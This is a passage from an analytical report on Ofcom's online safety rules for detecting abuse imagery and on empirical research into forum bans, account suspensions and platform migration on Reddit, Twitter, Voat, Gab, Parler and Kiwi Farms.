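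Ofcom could require each service to measure and publish its software's precision, which would show users how often its flags are wrong while leaving platforms some flexibility. A single limit on the false-alarm rate would not be enough on its own, because the same rate gives 0.9% precision on one service and 47% on another.

According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms*, services have had to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency since April 2026. A wrongly flagged user could therefore now face a police inquiry as well as a permanent ban. Under the 2025 draft, platforms were to consider the importance of minimising false reports and to prioritise reviewing content more likely to be a false alarm.

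Smith points out that the draft did not require a person to review every flagged file, and that a second automated system could apparently handle the files no person checked. If reviewers checked a random 10% of the 10,090 pictures flagged by the first tool, they would leave about 9,000 false alarms unchecked. When a flagged image is not on any hash list, the safest policy is for a person to look at it before the platform reports or bans the user. This takes less work with a more accurate tool, because it flags fewer images by mistake.

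### Privacy and encrypted messages

The Online Safety Act does not allow Ofcom's codes to recommend automated analysis of private content, so the duty to find previously unseen CSAM covers only public posts. This protects private conversations but leaves out many of the places where people swap synthetic images.

Martin reports that Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole encrypted group chat by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report, without having to read the messages. Ofcom still acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy", and a member who joined without understanding the group's purpose could come under suspicion with everyone else.

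Campaigners had asked Ofcom to go further and require client-side scanning, despite the dispute over whether it is compatible with end-to-end encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism.

Ofcom replied that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". It did not rule out client-side scanning in future, but left the matter to technology notices, which can cover private messages. The new rules also do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, although Ofcom warned that high costs or the need for a redesign would not by themselves exempt a company.

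A classifier on private devices would face a harder version of the base-rate problem than hash matching, because it would have to judge every new family photograph. If one private picture in a million were abusive, 10 million pictures would include 10 abusive ones. Even a classifier with a 0.001% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless pictures along with nine abusive ones, so only about 8% of the flagged pictures would be abusive. Reviewers outside the conversation could correct those errors only by looking at the 100 harmless private pictures.

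## Bans on forums and accounts within a platform

After a platform removes an abusive file, the person who posted it can post another, and the forum whose members wanted it is still open. The platform can also close the forum or group, which is called a community ban, or remove individual accounts. In its new measures, Ofcom recommends removing the accounts of adults found sharing CSAM.

Most research on bans concerns hate speech and political misinformation, where researchers can lawfully collect posts and count words. Its results apply only partly to abusive imagery.

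### How a ban could work

When a platform closes a forum, members lose its archive, its links and an easy way to find one another. Thomas and Wahedi (2023) argue in *Disrupting hate* that regrouping is hardest when a platform removes an organisation's leaders all at once, because no leader is left to guide people who return.

A ban can also shrink a person's audience. Devoted followers may search for the person elsewhere, but people who saw the posts only in their feeds probably won't.

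Norms may change more slowly. People pick up ways of talking from the forums they use and carry them into other conversations, so members of a banned forum may gradually stop using its language. Some may also behave better because they fear losing their own accounts.

None of this is certain to happen. Members can open a copy of the forum under another name, and anger at the ban can make some of them behave worse. There is also an argument for leaving hateful forums open, because closing them could spread hateful behaviour to the rest of the site. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) mentions a guideline for designing online communities, "take it outside", which implies that a hateful forum may keep such behaviour contained.

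### Difference-in-differences

Researchers cannot measure a ban's effect by comparing users' behavior before and after it alone, because other events may also affect that behavior. For example, the discussion site Reddit closed about 2,000 forums in June 2020, a month after the killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. If people wrote differently that summer, the cause might have been the protests, the pandemic or the ban.

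The usual solution is a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers choose a comparison group that the ban did not affect, and treat its change as an estimate of what would have happened anyway:

effect of the ban = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, applied this method to the 2020 ban. They used software to score comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and compared regular users of the 15 most popular banned forums with users from three large forums for news, politics and general questions. The table gives average scores for users who stayed on Reddit.

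| Group | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of banned forums | 0.147 | 0.141 | −0.006 |
| Comparison users | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.005 |

The published estimate is −0.006, a fall of 4.1%. The small discrepancy probably comes from rounding in the averages.

The method assumes that without the ban both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups changed in parallel before the ban, as Cima and colleagues did with monthly scores.

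The ban must also not affect the comparison group. If former members of a hateful forum moved into ordinary forums and made everyone there ruder, toxicity would rise in the comparison group, and subtracting that rise would make the ban look more effective than it was.

### Reddit's bans of 2015

Reddit consists of topic forums called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. In 2015 it closed several of them for harassment, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues did the first large study of the effects. They examined r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for posting pictures of overweight people to ridicule them, which had over 150,000 subscribers, and a second forum devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans.

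To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the 100 words most typical of each forum compared with the rest of Reddit. They then read examples and kept only the words that people mostly used for hate, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second. They matched each member who had posted at least five times with a similar user of related forums that Reddit had not closed. They judged similarity by account age, number of posts and the scores other users had given the person's comments.

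| Result | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Members who stopped posting | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| Matched users who stopped posting | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Change in hate words, short list | −91% | −81% |
| Change in hate words, full list of 100 | −82% | −59% |

The last two rows show how much the gap between members and matched users narrowed. Members who remained on the platform posted about as often as their matched users, so lower activity does not explain the fall in hate words.

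However, the count before the ban included posts in the two forums themselves, and the word lists came from those forums. Closing the forums removed such posts, so a steep fall was likely whether or not anyone changed their behaviour.

The researchers identified 1,201 forums where former members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 where former members of the racist forum did the same. They found no significant change in the use of hate words in those forums, among either the newcomers or the existing users. This is good evidence against the worry that a ban spreads the problem around a site. But it also suggests that the newcomers had not become much more polite in those forums, so a large part of the 81% and 91% falls probably came from losing the places where they had used such words.

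The ban still helped the people whose photographs r/fatpeoplehate had mocked. Members opened copies of the forum within days, but Reddit closed them or they died out in a few weeks. The ban's effect therefore depended on Reddit continuing to enforce it.

### The 2,000 forums closed in 2020

On 29 June 2020, Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed 2,000 forums at once. It did not suspend their users, so researchers could follow what the same accounts wrote elsewhere on the site. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, the economists Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) used an archive of nearly every public comment on Reddit that year, more than 2.1 billion. Removing comments by bots and comments in the banned forums left about 1.86 billion.

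Reddit named only the ten largest of the closed forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko used partial names and user counts to identify the 112 that had more than 100 daily users, so the study provides little evidence about the hundreds of very small ones. They counted as affected the roughly 190,000 people who had commented in at least one of the 112 forums between January and March. "Core users" were the quarter who had posted the largest share of their comments there, provided they had commented at least 50 times on Reddit overall.

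The main improvement on the 2015 study is to exclude comments in the banned forums both before and after the closure, so any remaining change is in how people behaved on the rest of Reddit.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted slurs from a dictionary instead of using toxicity software. Such software gives a very high score to swearing at a politician, which is rude but not hate speech. But a dictionary misses coded insults and hateful statements in ordinary words.

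After the ban, affected users wrote 0.384 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments than the comparison group's trend predicted. Di Lizia and Shevchenko describe this as a reduction of about 20%, based on the average of 1.86 for all Reddit users. The reduction is about 10% of the affected users' own average over the year, which was 3.81 per 1,000 comments. The 10% figure better reflects how much these users changed, and it is still a noticeable effect for a measure that suspended nobody.

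Most of the fall came from a change in how former members wrote, rather than from a move to politer forums. When the researchers compared them with other people in the same thread, the effect shrank only from 0.384 to 0.304. It would have disappeared if moving alone explained the fall. Stricter moderation is an unlikely cause, because it would affect everyone in a thread, unless moderators watched the former members more closely than others.

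Di Lizia and Shevchenko think changed norms explain the decline in slurs better than deterrence does. Reddit had banned forums rather than users, so individuals had little to gain from being careful. The decline was also gradual, levelling off after about ten weeks, whereas fear of another ban would probably have reduced slurs at once. Right-leaning users cut back most on antisemitic, homophobic and transphobic slurs, which they had seen more of in their forums, and left-leaning users cut back most on misogynistic ones, which had been common in theirs. The explanation fits these patterns well, but the study did not test it directly.

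### More comments and no rebuilt forums

Core users also commented more on the rest of Reddit after the ban. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report a 10% increase in their introduction but about 5% in their detailed results, so the size is uncertain. The increase came from left-leaning core users, who commented about 15% more, while right-leaning core users commented about as much as before. Users wrote more in forums they already used and tried new ones in the first few weeks.

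The researchers then checked whether the old communities had come back under other names. If they had, former members should have replied to one another more often than before. Such replies rose sharply in the week after the ban, probably because people were discussing it, and then returned to their earlier trend. This suggests that the communities did not regroup in public forums on Reddit, but the archive contains no private messages, so the researchers could not have detected a group that had moved into a private chat.

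The two groups did not always move in parallel before the ban, which is a problem for the method, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko created a placebo group from users of similarly sized forums that stayed open. Slurs did not fall in the placebo group, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the fall among affected users.

### Disagreements about who left

Studies of the 2020 ban disagree on whether it drove people off Reddit. Cima and colleagues found that 15.6% of regular users of the banned forums posted nothing in the following seven months, versus about 2% of comparison users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that users did not leave at an unusual rate.

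The different groups studied may account for much of this. Cima and colleagues followed people who had commented in a banned forum every month from December to March, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented even once. Casual users often come and go, which makes extra departures harder to detect. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also report departures by week, and for the users most involved in the banned forums the gap stayed within half a percentage point, though even that could add up to several points over half a year. Some committed members probably did leave, while the average person who had once commented in a banned forum probably did not.

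Departures also matter for the finding on activity. Di Lizia and Shevchenko left out weeks in which a person wrote nothing, so their estimate describes people who kept posting. Those people could write more even as a platform lost other members altogether. In Cima and colleagues' data, comments outside the banned forums fell by 32% in the affected group and by 28% in the comparison group. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) had also found large drops in activity among the most active users of the same 15 forums.

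Di Lizia and Shevchenko criticise earlier research for including the banned forums in its counts and so confusing censorship with changed behaviour. The criticism is fair to the 2015 study but wrong about *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the 2020 closures. That paper measured toxicity only in comments outside the banned forums. Its weakness was the lack of a comparison group. It reported a 6.6% fall in toxicity, while the later version, which had a comparison group, reported a 4.1% fall.

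Both versions found that about 5% of the users who stayed became much more toxic, with scores rising by more than 0.1 from an average of about 0.15. Some of these increases would have happened anyway, because individual scores also fluctuated in the comparison group. These users were not especially active and did not attract much attention. That limits the damage from hate speech, but one person with intimate images can do serious harm with a single post.

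### Removing individuals and organisations

Unlike closing a forum, which leaves its members on the platform, banning an account silences one person there. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) examined whether bans on three prominent figures backfired by drawing attention to them. The three were the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, the commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin.

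The study analyzed 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban, using an interrupted time series. This method extends the trend from before the ban and measures how far the later data depart from it. The method needs no comparison group, but something else that happened at the same time as a ban could distort the result.

Tweets mentioning the three men fell by 92% on average, so there was no lasting surge of attention on Twitter. Part of that fall was automatic, because a banned account posts no new tweets for people to reply to. The change among the men's supporters is a better guide to whether a ban alters other people's behaviour, and it was modest. Supporters posted about 13% less, and the toxicity of their posts fell by about 6%.

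Thomas and Wahedi, who worked at Meta, had data on what people viewed, which outsiders rarely see. They studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, and followed 26,359 people in those organisations' audiences. The removals happened on different dates, depending on how quickly investigators gathered evidence, so the researchers could compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs.

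Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 items a day that Facebook's classifier labelled hateful. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item less a day, a fall of about 10%. The fall remained when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had posted.

The audience did not replace the lost posts with similar ones from somebody else, as people would have done if they had been looking for hate. Thomas and Wahedi take this to suggest that the organisations had been pushing hate at people who were not seeking it. The closest followers did see and post more hateful content at first, but within about two months they saw and posted less than they had before the removals. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis, because Meta does not share data on individuals.

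### Twitter's removals after 6 January 2021

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Tech Policy Press, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that the removals reduced the circulation of misinformation on Twitter. Part of the reduction came from users who had followed the removed accounts and tended to share less misinformation afterwards.

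Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, point out that the removals affected everyone on Twitter to some degree. To get a comparison group, they matched Twitter users with similar accounts on Reddit. They had surveyed the Twitter users around the 2020 election and judged their politics each day by the news sites the users linked to. The Twitter users became more extreme immediately after the removals, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and HuffPost, and then moved gradually back towards the centre over the following year. The Reddit accounts showed neither pattern.

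Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, are more sceptical. They examined over 400 million tweets about vaccines from 2020 to 2022. The removals reduced activity among the accounts Twitter targeted, but tweets from those accounts and from politically similar ones then received more retweets per follower and linked to less reliable websites. They argue that Twitter's design makes it easy for people to find new routes to blocked material, because anyone can share anyone else's posts. They also note that McCabe and colleagues did not study separate communities or long-term effects.

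These findings can all be true because the *Nature* study measured misinformation in general over a short period, while Broniatowski and colleagues tracked one topic for almost three years. During those years, vaccines reached the public and Twitter changed its rules more than once, so the researchers describe most of their results as associations. Together, the studies give stronger evidence of a quick reduction in reach than of a lasting one.

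### What the measurements leave out

All of these studies measure speech, nearly all of it text. This limitation is clearest for r/fatpeoplehate, which was a picture forum. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted hateful words, so their count would have missed a mocking photograph with a harmless caption. None of the toxicity measures described here would detect a fake nude posted without comment.

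The studies also track accounts rather than people, so someone who abandons an account and opens another looks like one user who left and one who arrived. Researchers can measure changes in language only among users who stay. In Cima and colleagues' data, those who left had already been more toxic, so the studies provide the least evidence about the worst-behaved members.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* warns that counting public posts on one service misses passive viewing and movement to other sites. Viewing matters greatly for abusive imagery because most people who look at an image never comment on it.

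### From hateful words to abusive images

Closing a forum should also hinder the sharing of abusive imagery. A forum for sexual deepfakes stores files, sorts them by victim and lets people ask for more. If a platform closes the forum and deletes the files, they are no longer available at those addresses, which helps victims even if members' attitudes don't change. Closing the forum also ends its conversations, but members may have saved copies of the pictures and can post them in another forum.

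If the push-and-pull argument is right, a ban should work well on people who come across images without looking for them, and less well on people who seek them out. Suppose that 1,000 people see abusive images in a group, of whom 900 only see what others post and 100 search for files. If closing the group stops all 900 and ten of the searchers from viewing the images, the audience shrinks by 91%. But if the other 90 searchers were the people making and uploading the images, the supply of new images might hardly change.

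Thomas and Wahedi warn that criminal groups such as trafficking organisations may deal with their audiences differently from hate groups. A hate organisation wants to recruit, so it needs to be where the public is. People who trade CSAM have good reason to hide and may use a mainstream platform only to advertise or make contact, though a ban would still cut them off from newcomers.

A ban most plausibly changes norms among people who do not think of themselves as offenders. In a group where everyone posts fakes of classmates or colleagues, making one can seem ordinary, and a member who loses that group may come to see it differently. The gradual fall in slurs on Reddit offers some support by analogy. However, people used those slurs in public, among strangers who might object, while someone can make a fake nude alone and show it to nobody.

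Deterrence may be stronger for CSAM than it was on Reddit in 2020. Members of the hateful forums kept their accounts and faced no legal consequences, whereas a person banned for sharing CSAM may also be reported to the police. The threat is weaker for abusive images of adults, especially if the platform only removes the account.

Generative AI weakens bans in one respect, because people who can make images themselves depend less on a forum's archive. They may still depend on the forum for tools, requests and buyers. Closing it would therefore hinder beginners more than people who already have working software on their own computers.

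### Evidence from sexual deepfake forums

Reddit's 2018 ban on sexual deepfake forums would be the most direct test of these ideas, but the Reddit studies do not cover it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data end in December 2015, and the data on the later closures begin in December 2019, so these studies cannot show whether people made, shared or saw fewer fakes after the ban.

In the 2020 data, ten of the 112 closed forums that Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified fitted neither political side, and most of those ten contained extreme misogynistic sexual content. About 2,700 of the affected users belonged to this group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko give no separate estimate for these users, and a count of slurs would be a poor measure of what they did with images.

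A proper test of a forum ban would count images. A platform that closes a deepfake forum already holds the files, so it could use perceptual hashes to separate reposts from new pictures and record how many different people the pictures showed. It could then track former members across the rest of the service and compare them with users of other adult forums. It could also count views, as Meta did for hate organisations.

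Investigations finish at different times, so a platform can study the effects of bans without leaving abusive images online to create a comparison group, which no platform should do. Thomas and Wahedi used this variation in timing, and a platform could do the same with bans on groups that share sexual deepfakes.

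## Where banned users go and what happens when whole sites are cut off

A platform can follow banned users only while they stay on its own service. If they carry on elsewhere, its figures improve even though some of the harm has merely moved. Displacement is this movement of users or content to another service. Its importance depends on how many people move, how active they are afterwards and whom they can still reach:

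total views = people × posts per person × views per post, added up over every service

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each write 10 hateful posts a week, and 500 people see each post. After the platform closes the forum, 100 members stop posting, and 700 stay on the platform and write five such posts each a week. The other 200 move to a smaller site and write 40 each, but only 50 people see each post.

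| | Hateful posts a week | Views a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| After, on the old platform | 3,500 | 1,750,000 |
| After, on the new site | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| After, on both | 11,500 | 2,150,000 |

The platform can truthfully report a 65% fall in hateful posts. Across both services, hateful posts rise by 15%, but views of them fall by 57%. Researchers could therefore judge the ban a success or a failure, depending on what they counted.

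Views are a less useful measure for abusive imagery than for hate speech. A fake nude that 30 classmates see may do more damage than one that thousands of strangers see, and anyone can copy a file from an obscure site back to a popular one. The number of people still making and posting images therefore matters more for abusive imagery.

### From Reddit to independent websites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who believed they would stay lonely because of their looks. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and many moved to a backup site their moderators had built the year before.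 The table compares the 120 days on Reddit before each move with the 120 days on the new site after it.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

The number of people posting fell by 52% among the Trump supporters and 87% among the incels, but total posts fell by only about 10% for the Trump supporters and rose by about 15% for the incels. Gaps in the Reddit archive may make the earlier totals slightly too low. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report much larger falls in daily posts, of 55% and 73%, but those figures measure the break in each community's trend at the time of the move, not the change over the four months. Posting on the Trump site rose again during those months, possibly because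 of the protests after the killing of George Floyd.

The new sites also attracted fewer newcomers. The study's preprint, *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), estimates that the Trump community gained 78 fewer newcomers a day, a drop of about 30% from the earlier average. A community that attracts fewer newcomers may shrink over time, but 120 days is too short to tell.

The average user of the new Trump site posted about twice as often as the average user of r/The_Donald, and for the new incel site and r/Incels the ratio was about nine. This was because mainly the keenest members had moved, not because the bans had provoked people into posting more. The researchers found 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels with identical usernames on the old and new sites. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted less, by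 roughly 43% for the Trump supporters and 31% for the incels.

The tone of the Trump community did get worse. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average, and then slowly declined. The matched Trump supporters also became more toxic as individuals, so the loss of milder members cannot explain the whole change. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

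### From Reddit to Voat

Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with very little moderation, ran from 2014 to December 2020. Members of r/fatpeoplehate moved there after Reddit closed their forum in 2015. Members of r/GreatAwakening did the same after Reddit closed theirs in 2018. That forum promoted QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret group of powerful child abusers plotting against Trump.

Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, estimated what the members of each forum did next.

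| Response to the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 30% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

These percentages are rounded and rest on the assumptions that the extra people who joined the matching Voat forum in the six months after each ban came from Reddit, and that people who kept their usernames behaved like everyone else.

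The QAnon followers also rebuilt more of their community. About 17% of the pairs of users who had commented on the same Reddit posts did so again on Voat, more than chance would produce. For r/fatpeoplehate the figure was 9%, which chance could explain. QAnon followers who left Reddit completely wrote 11.3 messages a month on Voat, compared with 7.0 for those who used both sites. Overall, migrants from both forums posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the toxic share of their messages rose from 28% to 36% for the QAnon followers and from 25% to 35% for the r/fatpeoplehate users.

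Monti and colleagues suggest that a shared story binds people to a community more strongly than a shared habit of mockery. That is plausible, but the study covers only two forums. Voat was also tiny at the time of the 2015 ban, while by the 2018 ban it had more users and several QAnon forums, which may partly explain why the later migrants stayed together.

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted interactions in the matching Voat forums for 90 days before and after each Reddit ban. They rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for r/GreatAwakening. Not all of the new activity came from displaced users, because a widely reported ban can also attract curious people. For r/CringeAnarchy, activity on Voat had begun to rise just before the ban. Ahmed found no single pattern of migration across the bans.

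The newcomers also affected people who had joined Voat for other reasons. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied six of its general forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Average toxicity there doubled over the period of the Reddit bans. The researchers attribute the change to the number of newcomers, because few of them became central figures. However, they counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people with no connection to the banned forums.

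Voat never became a large substitute for Reddit. Regularly active users in the six general forums peaked at 11,267 just after the 2015 ban, then settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Reddit's forum for funny pictures alone had about 250,000 active users a month. The bans moved some hateful activity to a site with a far smaller audience, but they made that site worse for its existing users.

### After suspension from Twitter

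People suspended from Twitter face a similar choice. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit users on Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the American far right. The former Twitter users had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, a fall of 98%. They posted more often on Gab, but would have needed to post about 46 times as often as on Twitter to put the same number of posts in front of followers.

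About 60% of the former Twitter users were slightly less toxic on Gab, while 20% became much more toxic. Former Reddit users generally became more toxic. The study includes only people who joined Gab and kept their username, so it cannot show how many suspended users gave up. It probably over-represents active users who wanted their old followers to find them.

The hate group Britain First also lost most of its audience after Facebook banned it in 2018. It had over 1.8 million followers on Facebook but attracted far fewer on Gab and Telegram, according to research cited in *Banned* (Mitts, 2021).

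Mitts' own study concerns people who already had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Of the 2,200 whom Twitter suspended between September 2020 and February 2021, 745 were posting on Gab. Their score on an index of hate speech was about 17% higher in the 90 days after suspension than before it. But hate speech was rising across Gab during the US election and the attack on the Capitol. Subtracting the change among users whom Twitter had not suspended leaves an increase of only about 6%, which could be chance. Comparing the suspended users with others who had posted similar amounts of hate speech on Gab gives about 11%, which is weak evidence. The effect was clearer over the first 30 days, at 10% or 17% depending on the comparison group. Suspension probably did make these users more hateful on Gab for a while, but by less than the raw 90-day increase suggests.

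Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, held on to users better when they could not go back to Twitter. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still used both sites. On an average day, 53% of the banned group were active on Gettr, against 10% of the others. The broadcaster Joe Rogan brought many people to Gettr in January 2022 and quit after ten days. Many users left, but those banned from Twitter did not leave any faster than before.

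The two groups' posts on Gettr were, however, about equally toxic, and people who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could attack political opponents. In the published version of the study, Mekacher and colleagues add that greater use of Gettr was not associated with a substantial rise in toxicity over time. Moving to a fringe site therefore does not always make people more hostile.

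### Parler in 2021

Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, had around 2.3 million daily users. On 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler stayed offline until 25 February, when it returned with another host.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* used records from 112,705 Americans who had let the Nielsen Company track their browsing, in order to include people who moved to other services or only read posts. Use of other fringe services, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram, rose so much that total fringe use was higher during Parler's shutdown than before it.

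The political crisis could also have caused that rise, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe services but not Parler. The table gives the shutdown's estimated effect on the chance that a Parler user visited a service on a given day.

| Service | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 points |
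| Other fringe services | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe services together | no significant change | no significant change |

The first two rows do not add up to the third, because one person can visit several services on the same day.

Amazon's action emptied Parler but did not reduce its users' overall activity on fringe sites. With only 344 Parler users, the study could have missed a small fall. It also counted the days on which people visited a site, so it does not show whether they saw as much extreme material as before. Even so, it is the best test of displacement among these studies because it followed the same people across many services and included people who read without posting.

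### Kiwi Farms in 2022

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people and publish their private details, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign on Twitter to get technology companies to stop serving the site.

Kiwi Farms relied on other companies to host its files, register its domain name, carry its traffic and protect it from denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened as these companies withdrew.

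| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare ends its protection against attacks | activity falls by about 20%, and the forum continues at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, Cloudflare's Russian replacement, withdraws | the Russian address stops working |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement, and a domain provider withdraw | all addresses are offline by 18 September, including on the dark web |
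| 27 September | the operator restores the site | members return |
| 23 October | Zayo, a major network operator, blocks it | the forum is offline for a week |
| 30 October | the operator restores it again | the forum is mostly stable for the rest of the year |

The forum first gained publicity, with searches for its name rising sevenfold on 4 September. Visitors then moved from one address to the next as each stopped working. By 22 October, less than four weeks after the first recovery, nearly all traffic was back at the main address, at about half its earlier volume. Posts and threads also fell by about half. Vu and colleagues generally report the same fall in active users, although one passage puts it at around 30%.

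The most active 9% of members had written about 80% of all posts. About half of them posted again after 3 September, compared with 13% of the more casual members. These percentages cover everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have left years before the disruption, so it can't explain the absence of all the other 87% of casual members. The daily figures better show what the disruption changed.

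Almost 1,500 new people joined. For about two weeks their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual, then settled to the level of older members' posts. During the outages many members talked on Telegram, but they came back once the forum was working. There was no significant shift to its main rival, Lolcow Farm.

The operator proved more persistent than the campaigners. He controlled the forum's data, changed suppliers, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the site through his own company. The campaign peaked at nearly 900 tweets on 25 August and had almost vanished a few weeks later, when its supporters thought they had won. Kiwi Farms recovered from further attacks in 2023, but it ran mainly on the dark web from May to July and was unstable when it returned to the open web in late July.

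Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if its aim was to close the forum. Halving the forum's activity may still have spared some people from harassment, but the researchers could not tell because they had no data on offline harassment.

### Why the findings differ

Earlier studies of bans inside platforms found mostly favourable results. After Reddit closed some of its communities, for example, former members who stayed on the site used fewer slurs. The Parler and Kiwi Farms results concern different people and different outcomes, so they do not contradict these findings.

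Most members of a banned forum have other reasons to use the platform. Monti and colleagues estimate that about 80% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stayed on Reddit, where they spent time in forums with different norms. Parler's users had already chosen a fringe network, and losing it did not noticeably change how often they visited mainstream sites. They had less reason to join ordinary conversations and could choose from several similar services.

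A ban can also make a community look more extreme without changing how anyone behaves. Suppose a forum has 100 members who post equally often. For 80 of them, 5% of posts are toxic, and for the other 20, 20% are, so 8% of all posts on the forum are toxic. If only those 20 move to a new site and write as before, 20% of the posts there will be toxic. Studies that follow individuals, as with the Trump supporters, can separate this effect from a real change in behavior.

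Deplatforming most consistently reduces reach. People suspended from Twitter had far fewer followers on Gab, and Voat's audience was tiny compared with Reddit's. Results for activity are mixed, and toxicity rose in some groups but not in others. A smaller audience helps less when a small, determined group has singled someone out, as often happens to people depicted in sexual deepfakes.

None of these studies measured abusive images. The closest case is the picture forum r/fatpeoplehate, and relatively few of its members left Reddit for Voat. But those members could find other entertainment on Reddit. People who want CSAM or sexual fakes of a particular woman may not find an acceptable alternative on a mainstream platform, so they may behave more like Parler's users and look for another supplier.

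### What makes a removal last

A removal is less likely to last if users can move to a similar service. Gab, Rumble and Telegram were available when Parler went down. When Voat closed, roughly half of its QAnon users moved to another site, Poal, according to research cited by Vu and colleagues. A platform can close copies of a banned community on its own service, as Reddit repeatedly did with replacements for r/fatpeoplehate, but it has no power over a competitor.

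Preparation also seems to help a community survive. The backup site for r/The_Donald existed about eight months before Reddit restricted the forum, and it let people reserve their Reddit usernames. The incels' site began only when Reddit banned them. In the 120 days after each move, the Trump site had 48% as many people posting as its old forum, and the incel site had 13%. The communities differed in other ways, so preparation may explain only part of the gap.

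Independent sites have a further advantage because their owners can copy the whole archive to another server. When Reddit closes a forum, it removes the posts from public view, and the moderators cannot restore them there.

A committed core of operators and posters can keep a community going after most members leave. Vu and colleagues argue that cutting off services is unlikely to work well unless somebody also arrests, deters or otherwise stops the main operator. The history of Silk Road, an online drug market, only partly supports this. Police closed the site and its founder went to prison, but demand for drugs remained and the trade spread across several smaller markets.

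Co-ordination among companies affects how long a site stays offline. Kiwi Farms could usually replace a single supplier that withdrew, and it disappeared completely only after several had withdrawn. Even then, its two long outages lasted about a week each. The Parler researchers recommend acting against several fringe services at once, or before a period of unrest begins. Simultaneous action would leave users fewer places to go, but none of these studies has tested it.

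Cutting off whole sites would also give a few companies great power over what stays online. Cloudflare at first refused to drop Kiwi Farms because it thought removing customers over their content would set a bad precedent, and said it would rather follow court orders. It dropped the site three days later, citing an immediate threat to life and the slowness of the legal process. Vu and colleagues doubt that a regulator could act as fast as the companies if it needed a separate order against each one. They also argue that closing a whole community over one member's crime would rarely be proportionate.

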